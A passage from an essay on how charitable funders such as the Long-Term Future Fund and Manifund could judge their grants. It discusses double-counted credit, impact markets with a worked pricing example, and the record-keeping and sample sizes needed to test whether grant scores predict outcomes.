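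Several funders can also claim the same success. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, lists the training programme MATS among the fund's "great" grants, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive also presents MATS as one of his organisation's early bets. If each funder counts all of MATS's impact as its own, together they claim more good than MATS has done. Manifund tells donors that the first donation to MATS was worth far more than another one would be today. Knowing that a fund supported MATS therefore tells donors little about its judgement unless they also know when it gave.

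The critic who wrote about the $100,000 video game made the same mistake in the other direction. They mentioned many other disappointing grants but did not list them, so readers cannot tell how typical the game was.

### Paying early backers once results are known

Manifund would like early donors to earn real returns. In an impact market, investors fund a project at the start and receive shares in it, called impact certificates. If the project turns out well, a later funder pays a prize, which the shareholders divide. Manifund describes the certificates as "venture funding for charitable endeavors."

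Suppose investors can buy all the shares in the detector for $80,000, and a foundation promises $1 million if AI developers adopt it. An investor who puts the chance of adoption at 10% expects to receive $100,000 and buys, while one who puts it at 5% expects $50,000 and doesn't. The price works as a score, and investors who are often wrong lose money and influence. SFF similarly adjusts its speculators' budgets, but it rewards them for matching the recommenders' opinions before anyone knows the results.

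However, investors can't lose more than they paid. If the detector also had a 20% chance of doing serious harm, it would still offer them an expected $100,000, so they would still buy. The foundation would have to reduce the prize for projects that took such risks, even those that ended well.

An impact market also depends on the judges who award its prizes. In *Austin's Scores*, a judge in one trial says they expected to weigh the value of very different achievements, but spent much of the time checking whether people had delivered what they promised. The judge found it easier to compare projects within one familiar field, and could still imagine changing any of the dollar values by a factor of two.

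Manifund ran its two largest trials of impact markets on small projects related to forecasting. It built the first version of its website in under two weeks, then had little to do for six months while the grantees worked. It had hoped that small trials would prove the idea, but now thinks the system is too complicated to be worthwhile for small sums. Coordinating everyone takes a lot of work, and few people have both the skill and the time to act as investors. In 2026 one of Manifund's founders offered to lead a session on impact markets at a conference, and nobody signed up.

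The organisation still believes in the idea. It plans demonstrations with imaginary money, which don't require investors, and suggests that some founders set up companies instead of charities so that funders can buy ordinary shares.

### The record a funder would need

A funder can test its scores without creating a market. For each application, it would need to record:

1. every reviewer's score before discussion, the final score, and the reason for any decision that went against it
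2. a result that the project should achieve by a certain date, with the chance of achieving it with and without the grant
3. what had happened by that date, including for rejected projects that found money elsewhere
4. ratings of the results from at least two people who took no part in the decision and have not seen the scores

The second item takes the most time before a grant. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, one manager said the fund had not usually made such forecasts. In the manager's other work, writing a useful set of forecasts took at least five to ten hours. For 250 grants a year, that would be 1,250 to 2,500 hours, at a fund with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. A funder could write forecasts for a random sample of grants, or skip them if it only wanted to know whether high-scoring projects did better.

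The number of projects a funder has to follow depends on which ones it can observe and how many assessors judge each one. In the constructed round, a funder would need to judge about 145 of its winners to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the link between scores and results. With two independent assessors for each project, about 100 winners would be enough. If the funder could observe applicants from the whole range of scores, it would need only about 30, even with a single assessor.

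Most rejected projects never happen, and those that do are not typical of the rest because they have usually impressed another funder. To see how projects turn out across the whole range of scores, a funder would have to fund some low-scoring proposals chosen at random. Choosing at random only among proposals near the funding cutoff is cheaper, but it mainly measures the effect of receiving a grant. The scores there are too similar to show whether a higher score means a better project.

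The LTFF already had much of this record, including its managers' votes on both funded and rejected applications, regular progress reports, and hundreds of finished projects. It lacked a consistent, independent judgement of the results. If two assessors each spent four hours on each of 100 projects, the work would take 800 hours, or about five months for one person. A participant in the 2024 discussion suggested spending $60,000 on a review of roughly that length, or 2% of three years' grants at $1 million a year.

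Someone could still do this if the votes have been kept. According to *Closing the LTFF*, some of the fund's managers plan to keep making grants elsewhere. The results of this work would help donors decide how much to trust them.

A funder can publish the correlation between its scores and its results, and the number of projects behind it, without identifying anyone. Privacy is a concern when publishing details of individual projects. Sempere kept his project-by-project ratings private because a bad or mistaken one could hurt a grantee, and the LTFF fictionalised the borderline cases it published.
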